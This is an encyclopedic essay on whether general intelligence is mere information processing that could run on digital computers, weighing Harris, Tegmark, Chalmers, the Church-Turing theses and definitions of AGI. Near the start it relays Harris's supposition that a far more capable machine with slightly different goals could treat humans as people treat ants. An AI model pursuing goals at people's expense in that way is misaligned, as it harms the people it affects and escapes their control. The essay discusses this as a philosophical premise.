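# Whether general intelligence is only information processing or needs a biological brain

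## What the claim says and why arguments about AI danger use it

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to build machines that can do what people need intelligence for, such as reasoning, planning, learning and using language. Whether a machine could match or outdo a human brain at these tasks depends partly on what intelligence is. One common view is that intelligence is information processing, and that a brain is only one of the physical systems that could do it. Critics argue that brains, or living bodies, contribute something a computer cannot. The dispute comes from the philosophy of mind, but it matters in practice because many warnings about AI start from the premise that intelligence is information processing.

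### Harris's three assumptions

The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris gave a widely watched TED talk in June 2016, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He said that anyone who doubts superintelligence, an artificial system far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task, must find fault with one of three assumptions. The assumptions are that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their intelligent machines, and that humans are not at or near the peak of intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, soon published a summary of the talk. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) presented the same three assumptions as all that a person has to accept.

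The argument assumes that people will keep improving intelligent machines. Harris argues that intelligence is so valuable, for curing diseases or understanding economies, that only a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war would make people stop. He adds that the speed of progress doesn't matter, since any progress will eventually lead to machines with general intelligence.

The assumption about the peak concerns how far machine intelligence could go. If the cleverest humans were already close to the limit, machines would catch up and then stall. Harris thinks the range of possible intelligence extends well past John von Neumann, the mathematician he picks as a candidate for the smartest person who ever lived. He also argues that speed alone would put machines far ahead. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of university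 researchers would do some 20,000 years of their work in a week. The danger comes from this gap in competence. People don't hate ants, but they destroy them to put up a building, and a far more capable machine whose goals differed slightly from ours might treat us the same way.

Neither of these assumptions addresses whether machines can have the kind of intelligence that people have. Harris needs the claim about information processing for that. Without it, "any progress is enough" is arithmetically false, because a machine that gains half a point, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, improves forever but never gains more than one point in total. Steady improvement leads to general intelligence only if no ceiling prevents it, and Harris expects no such ceiling because he thinks brains and machines both process information.

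Harris supports the claim by pointing out that machines already perform some narrow tasks at a superhuman level, and that "mere matter" can produce general intelligence, as it has in human brains. By general intelligence he means the ability to think flexibly across many domains, though other people define it differently and some doubt that it has a clear meaning. The first point is real evidence, but only about those narrow tasks. The second shows that general intelligence requires nothing supernatural, but not that any other arrangement of matter could produce it. Leaves are made of atoms too, and nobody concludes from this that a computer could photosynthesise. Harris needs a reason to think that intelligence, unlike photosynthesis, can carry over from one material to another.

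Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same step in fewer words at the University of Toronto in 2025. He told the audience that "the brain is a biological computer" and asked why a digital one could not do the same things. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he called this the "one sentence summary" of why AI will be able to do everything people can. Understanding what could justify this step requires knowing what computing is.

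### Information, algorithms and the universal machine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes four meanings of "information". In thermodynamics, any difference between two distinguishable states of a thing carries information, so even a cooling cup of tea has some. In communication theory, information measures how much a receiver can learn from a message about what the sender sent. A signal can also carry information by reliably occurring with something else, as smoke does with fire. And the word "fire" carries information in the everyday sense of having a meaning, even when nothing is burning. The thermodynamic sense is not enough for a theory of intelligence, which needs states that stand for something. In this debate, information processing is therefore best taken as changing physical states that stand for something, according to rules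 that depend on what distinguishes the states and not on their material.

Computation is information processing that follows an algorithm, a finite list of exact steps that a machine can follow. One example is the method children learn at school for adding numbers. They start at the right, add the digits in the column, write down the last digit of the result, and carry the rest to the next column. This takes no insight, which is why a machine can do it.

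A mechanical adding machine and an electronic circuit can both add 7 and 5. In the adding machine, a wheel with ten positions starts at 7 and someone turns it five steps. As it passes from 9 to 0, a tooth pushes the neighbouring wheel from 0 to 1. The first wheel stops at 2, so the wheels show 12. An electronic circuit holds the same numbers in binary, as patterns of high and low voltage set by transistors, with 0111 for 7 and 0101 for 5. It adds them column by column, using the rule that 1 and 1 make 0, carry 1, and gets 1100, which is binary for 12.

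Neurons can follow that binary rule as well, at least idealised ones. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts suggested in 1943 that neurons work like the logic gates of a circuit, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* recounts. For the right-hand column, let one model neuron fire only if both of its inputs fire. That neuron stands for the carry. Let another fire if at least one input fires, unless the carry neuron silences it. That one stands for the digit to write down. Two inputs firing together then give 0, carry 1, exactly as in the circuit. (A child who adds 7 and 5 almost certainly does not do it this way, and real neurons are far messier.)

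The rules for adding refer only to digits and carries, so any material, whether brass, silicon or cells, can be used to add if it has enough distinct states and its parts interact in the right pattern. A process is called substrate independent if it can take place in many materials without any difference that matters to the process. Many other things do depend on the material, such as speed. Transistors add much faster than wheels, and Harris's argument from speed relies on this kind of difference, since Harris assumes that thinking is the same in silicon as in neurons but a million times faster.

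Digital computers, like the circuit, work on strings of separate, distinguishable states. Analog computers work on quantities that can vary smoothly, such as a voltage that can take any value in a range. Below, "computation" means digital computation unless it is described as analog.

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of instructions. He then proved that one such machine can imitate all the others by taking another machine's table as part of its input and carrying out the instructions in it. This universal machine can carry out any algorithm, given enough time and memory. Ordinary computers are also universal, except that their memory is limited.

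The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, justifies the phrase "any algorithm". It holds that a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out with pencil and paper by following exact instructions, without ingenuity. Almost all logicians accept it.

Universality helps to explain why computers seemed such promising candidates for minds. Flexibility seems to be the mark of general intelligence, and a universal machine can carry out any task that has a procedure. But a machine can be universal without being intelligent, as an old office computer is. If some algorithm produces intelligent behaviour, a universal machine can run it, but universality doesn't guarantee that such an algorithm exists, that anyone can find it, or that it would run in less than a million years. Algorithms also have limits. All possible Turing machines can be put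 in a numbered list, but there are too many functions on whole numbers to list this way. Most of these functions are therefore non-computable, which means that no algorithm can work them out, however much time and memory it has.

### From computing to thinking

Computationalism is the view that thinking is computation and that the brain is intelligent because of the computations it performs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that supporters believe the mind is literally a computing system, and that the same abstract description could apply to "silicon chips, or neurons, or pulleys and levers". They need not believe that the brain resembles a laptop or that anyone could program it. Most Turing machines are not programmable either, so the objection that brains do not run software is weaker than it sounds.

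People often confuse this claim with functionalism, a close relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes it as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in a larger system, whatever it is made of. Very roughly, pain is the state that injury tends to cause and that causes distress, a wish for it to stop, and wincing. In humans, activity in certain nerve fibres may play that role. On this view, if some silicon state played it in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain. The idea has roots in Thomas Hobbes's 1651 claim that reasoning is "nothing but reckoning". The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave functionalism its computational form in the 1960s by comparing mental states to the states in a Turing machine's table.

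Functionalism does not imply computationalism, however. Functionalism is about what mental states are and leaves open whether the roles in question are computational, while computationalism is about what kind of process thinking is. A functionalist could believe that only an analog system, or some more unusual kind of system, can fill the roles that human thoughts fill. That person would accept that minds can exist in many materials and still doubt that a digital computer will ever have one.

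### Three readings of the claim

"Intelligence is information processing" can therefore mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

The most modest reading is that brains process information. Hardly anyone denies this in some sense, but the sense is hard to specify. Too loose a definition would count even a rock warming in the morning sun. If we label its temperature 0, 1, 0, 1 as it rises degree by degree, the rock has "computed" the sequence 0101, which a simple switching circuit also produces. One common objection to counting this is that the labels don't specify what the rock would do in other conditions, such as in the evening, when it would cool from the same starting temperature. Kersten (2026), in *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation*, remarks that the intuitive line between a brain or laptop and a rock or bucket of water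 is harder to justify than one might expect. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, thinks we can take the idea of a computing brain literally, but warns that without empirical criteria it remains a matter of perspective. Even if we found such criteria and brains met them, very little would follow about machines, because brains do many things besides processing information, and some of those might be essential to intelligence.

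A stronger reading rules that out. It says that intelligence consists only of processing information, so anything that did the right processing would be intelligent, whatever else did or didn't go on inside it. Substrate independence enters with this reading, and so does the real philosophical commitment, because no list of what brains do can by itself establish that nothing else matters. Even this reading doesn't establish that a computer could be intelligent, since it doesn't say what kind of processing is involved. Neurons fire or stay silent, which looks digital, but the timing of their firing varies continuously, and some researchers conclude that the brain's processing is neither fully digital nor fully analog.

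The strongest reading adds that a digital computer could do the processing. A year before the talk, Harris (2015) noted in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* that the "salty porridge" inside our heads has general intelligence, and he saw no reason why "a suitably advanced digital computer" could not have it too.

The Church-Turing thesis does not supply this last step. It concerns what a person can work out by rote, and leaves open whether an algorithm can compute everything that a brain, a river or a star does. Some people nevertheless reason that because computers can compute anything computable, they can compute whatever the brain does. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls this mistake the Church-Turing fallacy, and it is easy to make. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a post on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini describes his astonishment at finding a perfect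 example in a new encyclopedia's entry on AI, published under his own name.

The step requires a claim about physics, such as that a universal machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) treats that as an open question. Some equations in mathematical physics have solutions that no algorithm can approximate, but nobody knows whether the starting conditions they require can occur in nature. A believer in machine intelligence can fairly reply that only the brain matters here, and that a warm, wet, noisy organ is unlikely to behave in a way no algorithm can approximate. That seems reasonable, but it is an assumption about brains that the mathematics of computation does not settle.

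Simulation alone isn't enough either. The American philosopher John Searle considers it obvious that a computer could simulate the operations of the brain (Searle 2002), but he denies that running the program would give the computer any understanding. So the strongest reading has to include the one before it: intelligence is nothing more than information processing, and digital computers can do that kind of processing.

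The argument about danger does not depend on quite all of that. A machine would not have to copy the brain's processing if some other processing made it equally capable. An approximation might be enough, since people's brains differ and all of them work. Harris's official wording also mentions only "physical systems", which could include analog chips or devices nobody has thought of. But he assumes that people will keep improving their machines, and the machines they are improving are overwhelmingly digital computers. If general intelligence needed a different sort of machine, decades of better digital hardware and software might not come close to producing it. The argument therefore depends on machines of roughly the present kind being able to do whatever processing general intelligence takes. That is close to the strongest reading, but the fact Harris offers in support, that brains are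 made of atoms, supports only the most modest one. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher David Chalmers are among those who have tried to justify the stronger reading with arguments for substrate independence.

### Intelligence, consciousness and the objections

This argument doesn't require machines to be conscious. It treats intelligence as the ability to learn, plan, solve problems and achieve goals, which is a separate matter from whether a system experiences anything. Harris sets consciousness aside, saying that machines could treat us as we treat ants "whether they're conscious or not". Kalvapalle (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*, also separates the two, listing whether AI has subjective experience and whether it could outmanoeuvre humans as different questions that Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took up in a lecture.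 Understanding is harder to separate from consciousness, because some philosophers regard it as an ability and others think it requires a conscious mind.

Critics object to different parts of the claim. Some say "general intelligence" has no clear definition, so nobody can say what machines are supposed to acquire. Searle argues that a program only manipulates symbols by their shape, and that this can never amount to knowing what they mean. Others argue that only living things, which have to keep themselves going, can discover new meanings and uses in their surroundings. Some doubt that brains can be simulated, because they think brains are too complex for any mathematical model to capture. And some researchers agree that brains compute but think this computation can't be separated from the brain's physical make-up and energy use, so a digital machine running the "same" computation would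 leave part of it out.

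## The case that intelligence does not depend on what it is made of

Harris calls his claim about information processing "a little bit more than an assumption", because he thinks two known facts support it. Machines outdo people at some narrow tasks, and the matter in human heads has general intelligence, which he defined in 2015 as "the ability to learn new concepts and employ them in unfamiliar contexts". The two facts are stronger evidence together than either is alone, because chess computers show that playing chess doesn't require living tissue, and brains show that a physical thing can be generally intelligent. They don't settle whether the abilities machines lack are of the same kind as the ones they have. Harris assumes that they are, and expects that people who keep building "systems of atoms" with more and more intelligent behaviour will eventually reach general intelligence.

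The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker, in an essay for the collection *Possible Minds*, gives a reason to think that intelligence does not depend on what it is made of. On his account, knowledge consists of patterns in matter or energy that correspond systematically to states of the world. Reasoning consists of physical operations that transform those patterns while preserving the correspondence. Purpose is a form of control, in which a system acts to reduce the difference between the current state and its goal. A car's navigation system does all three in a simple way. It stores a pattern that corresponds to the roads, computes a route the car can drive, and computes a new one after a wrong turn. Pinker's account does not mention cells, and he thinks intelligent machines confirm that information processing is sufficient for intelligence.

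Current AI systems show that the abilities they have do not require a biological brain, and they have considerably more intelligence than the systems of 2016. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists recent feats that include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafting fixes for them. Such examples can reduce the number of abilities that might need a brain, but showing that no ability needs one requires an argument about intelligence in general.

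### Tegmark's argument from waves

*Substrate-Independence* (Tegmark, 2017) begins with the example of sound. Physicists can calculate how a sound fades with distance, bends through a doorway or echoes off a wall without knowing what air is made of. The wave equation, ∂²p/∂t² = c²∇²p, relates how the pressure p at a point changes over time to how it differs from the pressure nearby. The equation depends on the gas only through c, the speed of the wave, which is about 300 metres per second in air. Physicists used the equation long before they established that atoms exist.

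Tegmark argues that computation is independent of its material in the same way. All universal computers can perform the same computations, so a superintelligent character in a computer game could not tell whether she ran on a phone or a desktop, or on transistors or optical circuits. This independence has let engineers repeatedly replace computer hardware without changing the software. Tegmark estimates that computing has become a million million million times cheaper since his grandmothers were born. He concludes that intelligence "doesn't require flesh, blood or carbon atoms".

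He argues that most details of the material make no difference. A wave can cross a whole lake while the water molecules mostly bob up and down. Some matter is still necessary, since sound needs some gas and a computation needs something that can form logic gates, connected neurons or other suitable parts.

Tegmark overstates what Turing did by crediting him with a proof that computation is independent of its material. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Turing proved only that a universal machine can do the work of every other Turing machine. That theorem compares abstract machines and has nothing to do with materials. Tegmark's argument doesn't need it, because the example of addition already shows that the same computation can take place in different materials, and decades of engineering have confirmed this.

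The argument is that computation can take place in many materials, that intelligence is a kind of computation, and that intelligence can therefore take place in many materials. The second premise is the weak point. The comparison with waves helps explain the first premise, but it doesn't show that thinking is like sound and addition rather than like photosynthesis, which depends on particular materials.

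Tegmark notes that a surfer usually cares about a wave's height and position, not its molecules, and something similar seems true of intelligence. A leaf has to make real sugar, because a description of sugar provides no energy. Intelligence produces answers, plans and decisions, and a proof or a chess move is the same whatever produced it. This is probably the best reason to group intelligence with computation. It isn't conclusive, because a product can be pure information even if making it takes more than information processing. A wine taster's verdict is only information, but reaching it takes a nose or some other chemical sensor.

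Even for sound, speed doesn't fully determine how a wave travels, since damp air and dry air absorb high notes at different rates. Physicists have measured which properties of a gas matter for which purposes, but nobody has a comparable list of the brain's properties. Tegmark himself conceded in 2017 that people did not yet understand intelligence well enough to build machines with all human abilities.

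### Chalmers's argument from brain emulation

A sufficiently complete copy would make such a list unnecessary, since nobody has to know which details of a brain matter if the copy includes them all. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, bases an argument on this possibility. By "AI" he means artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. By "emulation" he means a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument is:

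1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are things that could stop people from using the capacity once they had it, such as a disaster or a decision not to.

**The brain is a machine.** Chalmers means only that the brain is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no sign that the brain is an exception. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows human minds are not machines. According to the theorem, any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and Lucas believed that people could nevertheless see that these statements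 were true. Another objection is that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain and helps to cause behaviour. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he finds little evidence for a form this strong. He thinks the brain is probably a machine.

Chalmers argues that we will be able to emulate the brain because computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and a close enough simulation of any machine's microphysics would emulate that machine. He adds that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems, and he sees no sign of a limit. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose both denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies, among other things, that an AI need not be a computational system at all. With this reply he can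 keep his conclusion that there will be AI, but he gives up the claim that a digital computer would be enough.

**Emulating the brain would produce AI.** An emulation by definition reproduces the brain's approximate behaviour, and Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is measured by behaviour alone. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block object that a system could behave like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by stipulation and does not refute it.

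Given these definitions, the claim that the brain is a machine is modest, and the claim that an emulation would be intelligent is nearly true by definition. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that we will be able to emulate the brain. Past progress gives that claim only limited support, because steady progress can run into a barrier. Weather forecasting, for example, has improved for decades, but chaos still prevents exact forecasts more than a few weeks ahead. Chalmers could fairly reply that an emulation would only have to behave like an intelligent person, not predict what a particular person will say. A weather model can likewise keep producing realistic weather long after it has stopped predicting the actual weather.

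Emulation would also lead only to human-level intelligence. Chalmers notes that beyond a certain level of accuracy, making the copy of a brain more accurate does not make it cleverer. Emulated brains might still help people reach superintelligence by running on faster hardware or in large groups, or by showing researchers how thinking works.

### Chalmers's argument from evolution

Chalmers has another argument that does not involve copying a brain. He argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI before long. Evolution works without intelligence or foresight, and human engineers have both, so in principle they should be able to do so much faster.

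Chalmers mentions several ways to resist the argument from evolution. Someone could deny that evolution produced intelligence, or say that it did so in a way nobody can reproduce mechanically, perhaps because it had help from a superintelligent being or nonmechanical processes, took an enormous amount of luck, or had a history too complex to duplicate. In response, Chalmers rewords the argument to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". People who believe in divine help or extraordinary luck must then deny that premise outright. Chalmers thinks the premise is plausible.

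The new wording doesn't deal with the complex history. Billions of years of organisms competing in changing surroundings could be mechanical and still be far too much to reproduce. Engineers might not have to reproduce it, since they can aim at intelligence directly, but then the argument depends on how good their shortcuts are. Luck is also harder to rule out than it looks, because any creature able to ask about it will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, whether that happens on most planets or on one in a trillion.

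The argument also has little to do with materials. Evolution made intelligence out of cells, which shows that an unguided physical process can produce intelligence, but not that silicon can support it. Chalmers suggests evolving a population of AI programs through variation and selection, but this would work only if a program could have the relevant kind of intelligence.

### From a physical brain to a digital computer

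The case for digital machines rests mainly on the claim that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes. The general form of this claim is the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a universal machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. This differs from the ordinary Church-Turing thesis, which concerns only work done by rote.

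The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version in 1985. Deutsch's version required a perfect simulation, which he acknowledged no Turing machine could achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the quantities in classical physics vary continuously while a Turing machine works in separate steps, so the machine can only approximate them. Deutsch therefore introduced a universal quantum computer and said, without proof, that it could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The version that requires only "any specified degree of accuracy" avoids this difficulty, and it is enough for Chalmers's argument because an emulation only has to reproduce approximate behaviour.

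Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject the idea that machines could have general intelligence, but in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) they set out the argument that a computer could simulate the brain. According to this argument, the brain is a finite physical system and physical laws govern how it changes, so by Deutsch's principle a universal quantum computer can simulate it to arbitrary precision. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain is physical, but reply that the principle is a conjecture and that using it to simulate a brain would require the right equations and the brain's exact starting state, which they think nobody can obtain.

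The claim that no physical machine can compute more than a Turing machine is a conjecture, and mathematics alone could not prove it. A hypothetical machine might take one second over its first step, half a second over the next, then a quarter, and so on. It would finish infinitely many steps within two seconds. It could then determine whether any given Turing machine ever stops, which no Turing machine can do in every case. It would write "no", run the other machine, and change the answer to "yes" if that machine stopped. After two seconds the answer would be correct. This description contains no contradiction, so *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) treats the limits of computers as a matter for physics.

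The evidence for the thesis is still considerable. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) cites the many physical systems that researchers have already simulated on computers. The paper also mentions a proposal to adopt the thesis as an axiom of physics. The second law of thermodynamics is a precedent, as it began as the repeated experience that nobody could build a perpetual motion machine. The logician Robin Gandy gave a more mathematical argument in 1980. He assumed, among other things, that a mechanism's parts cannot be smaller than a certain size and that signals cannot exceed a certain speed. From these assumptions he derived that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any deterministic mechanism that works in discrete steps.

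Gandy's argument doesn't cover continuous systems, and the brain may be one. Other researchers have described discrete devices that also fall outside it, such as a computer that uses the slowing of time by gravity to work out functions that no Turing machine can compute. These devices matter for the thesis as a universal law, but hardly for brains, since nobody suggests that anything similar happens in them. Genewein and colleagues call it "a widely accepted conjecture" that Turing machines can simulate all physical processes with finite resources, and name Penrose as a dissenter. The conjecture seems likely to hold for brains in particular.

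Copeland and Shagrir's *Physical Computability Theses* distinguishes modest, bold and super-bold variants of the thesis. The modest variant covers only physical systems that compute, so applying it to the brain would assume that the brain computes, which is part of what is in dispute. Chalmers's argument needs the bold variant, which covers physical systems in general. The super-bold variant adds that a universal machine can calculate every aspect of a system's behaviour, including what the system will do in the long run.

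Evidence against the super-bold variant is not evidence against machine intelligence, though people can easily mistake one for the other. The mathematician Toby Cubitt and his colleagues proved, for example, that no algorithm can decide in every case whether certain model materials have a gap between their lowest energy level and the next. But a computer may be able to simulate a system step by step even if no algorithm can answer every question about it. One computer can imitate another perfectly, even though no general method exists for telling whether a program will ever stop.

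Harris and Tegmark both need something like the bold variant, but neither establishes it. Harris points out that brains are made of atoms, but a non-computable process could take place in atoms too. In the closing minutes of his talk, he moves from "information processing" to "some appropriate computational system" as if they were the same, though a system could process information in a way that no digital computer can reproduce. Tegmark shows that a computation can move from one computer to another, but comparing computers with waves cannot establish whether brains perform that kind of computation.

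### What universality leaves out

If the bold variant of the Church-Turing thesis is true, a universal machine could produce the same outputs as a brain from the same inputs, to any chosen accuracy. But it might still be far too slow or expensive to be useful. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) points out that the thesis does not specify how long a simulation would take. It does not specify how much energy or money a simulation would require either.

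The extended Church-Turing thesis is a separate conjecture about time. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the computer scientist Andrew Yao, if some device computes a function in T steps, a Turing machine can compute it in T^k steps, where k is a fixed number that depends on the problem. The Turing machine could still be much slower. If T is a million and k is 3, it takes 10^18 steps. At a billion steps per second, the original device would finish in a thousandth of a second and the Turing machine in about 32 years. The conjecture may also be false, since quantum computers might solve some problems much faster than it allows.

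Intelligence depends a great deal on speed. A pedestrian who took 32 years to work out that a car was coming would have shown little intelligence. A slow enough simulation of a brain would have the same input-output function as the brain but almost none of its practical abilities.

Simulating a brain particle by particle would be extraordinarily slow. A full description of n quantum particles with two states each can take 2^n numbers, so 300 particles could need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Landgrebe and Smith put the number of interacting particles in a brain at roughly 10^26. Anyone who emulates a brain on a real computer will therefore have to work at a coarser level, such as neurons and their connections, and leave out most of the physics. The physical thesis does not guarantee that this will work, because it implies success only if the simulation includes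 enough detail. The modeller will have to learn from experiments which details matter, although a complete copy was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

The same problem weakens Harris's argument from the speed of electronic circuits. Circuits a million times faster than the brain's would make thinking a million times faster only if the machine needed roughly as many sequential steps as the brain does. If reproducing one step in a neuron took a million steps in a circuit, the advantage would disappear.

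A machine could also be more efficient than a brain, because two methods of computing the same function can take very different numbers of steps. A child could add seven million and five million by counting upwards for months, or do it in seconds by the column method. Brains evolved under tight limits on energy, size and materials, and their methods may not be the most efficient ones for a computer. A machine that used a better method instead of copying the biology might be far faster than any emulation, and perhaps faster than a brain.

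### The advantages of digital systems

Genewein and colleagues start from software. An AI system's code describes it completely, and they infer that the same system can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer. This is a more modest claim of substrate independence than Tegmark's. It concerns moving a program between digital computers, which people do every day, and it would hold even if human intelligence could exist only in living tissue. The report lists six advantages of AI over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power.

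| Advantage | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Current language models can take in several books within seconds. |
| Internal processing speed | More computing power can make a system think faster or pursue more lines of thought at once. |
| Working memory and memorisation | A system can keep far more in mind than a person can, and today's systems have already memorised large parts of the internet. |
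| Substrate independence | A system could move to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly while it is running. |
| Lossless replication | Operators can copy a system exactly, including its memories, and can pause, back up and restart the copies. |
| Sharing of experience | Systems can store and replay one another's experiences, and identical systems can directly pool what they learn. |

People have nothing like the last two. A surgeon with thirty years' experience can teach students but cannot be copied into a thousand surgeons with the same experience.

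The report also mentions disadvantages of digital systems, which may use more energy than analog ones and have to convert signals whenever they deal with the physical world. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that a slow connection to the world can be useful. Because people can take in and pass on so little information, they have to form deep models of the world and of each other, and a machine that exchanges data much faster may never need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give large models at least some grasp of human abstractions, though they are unsure whether that is enough.

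They nevertheless think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. The six advantages make this plausible for a system that already has general intelligence. But they give no reason to think that a system will become generally intelligent, because operators can also copy a spreadsheet program, pause it and move it to a faster computer.

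## The objection that general intelligence has no clear definition

People disagree about what it would mean for a machine to have general intelligence. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with general intelligence at about the human level. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered neither evidence nor definitions.

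Critics can make the same complaint about Harris's premise. Without a definition of general intelligence, nobody can say that it is information processing, and the forecast that machines will have more of it than people has no clear meaning.

A missing definition isn't always a serious problem. People worked with acids and heat long before anyone could say what either was, because they mostly agreed on which things were sour or hot. The objection becomes serious if people can't agree on which things are generally intelligent, or if "general intelligence" covers abilities that have little to do with each other, because better wording would not solve either problem.

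The history of the term gives some grounds for suspicion. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that "AGI" caught on around 2000 as the name for an ambition, among researchers who thought their field had become too absorbed in single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as a slight on everyone else's work. Later, when robots kept failing at tasks such as doing laundry and turning doorknobs, common definitions dropped physical tasks, and AGI came to mean roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter instead defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a standard that changes as the economy changes.

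### The g factor in psychology

Psychologists used the idea of general intelligence long before computers existed. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at completing number series. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a common factor, which he called g, explains these correlations. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is a × g + s, where g is the same for every test that person takes, a is how heavily the test depends on g, and s is the person's ability at whatever only that test requires.

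Modern psychologists put g at the top of a hierarchy called the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities below g, such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory, and more than 80 narrow abilities below those.

The correlations are well established, but researchers dispute what they mean. Chalmers cites the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argues that g is a statistical artefact. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson had shown in 1916 how that could happen. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, even though nobody has any general ability.

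Whoever is right about g in people, it is of little use for machines. Psychologists calculate g from differences between people, and a correlation that holds among people need not hold among other things. Language models can already beat the average person on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, rightly deny that this gives them human-level general intelligence. IQ tests are evidence of broader abilities only in humans, because psychologists have checked the connection only in humans.

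### Achieving goals and learning skills

A definition for machines therefore has to say what intelligence is without relying on how people happen to vary. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

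The agent, π, is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, that responds to those actions, and E is the set of all environments that an algorithm could produce. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sign Σ means adding up the results for all environments, and the total, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

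The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. The reward from an environment that takes a 10-bit program to describe is multiplied by 1/1,024, and the reward from one that takes 20 bits is multiplied by about one millionth. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones.

Nobody can calculate this score, because no algorithm can compute K in general. K also depends on the programming language used to write the programs. If changing the language shortens one environment's program by 20 bits, that environment's weight rises about a millionfold, which may change how two agents rank.

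Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, that high scores are impossible. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. But the theorem treats all problems equally, while Legg and Hutter give most of the weight to simple ones, so it doesn't rule out an agent that does well by their measure. The better objection is that there is no way to measure an agent's score, and Legg and Hutter concede that turning the formula into a test would take further work.

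The formula depends only on what an agent does and doesn't define intelligence as a kind of computation. The agent with the highest possible score, a mathematical ideal that Hutter named AIXI, is non-computable. This definition leaves open whether a digital computer could be as intelligent as a person.

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that measuring performance doesn't measure intelligence, because designers can improve a system's performance by giving it more practice or building in knowledge. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the new situations differ from the old ones. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play chess equally well, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million.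 By this definition, the first showed more intelligence in learning chess.

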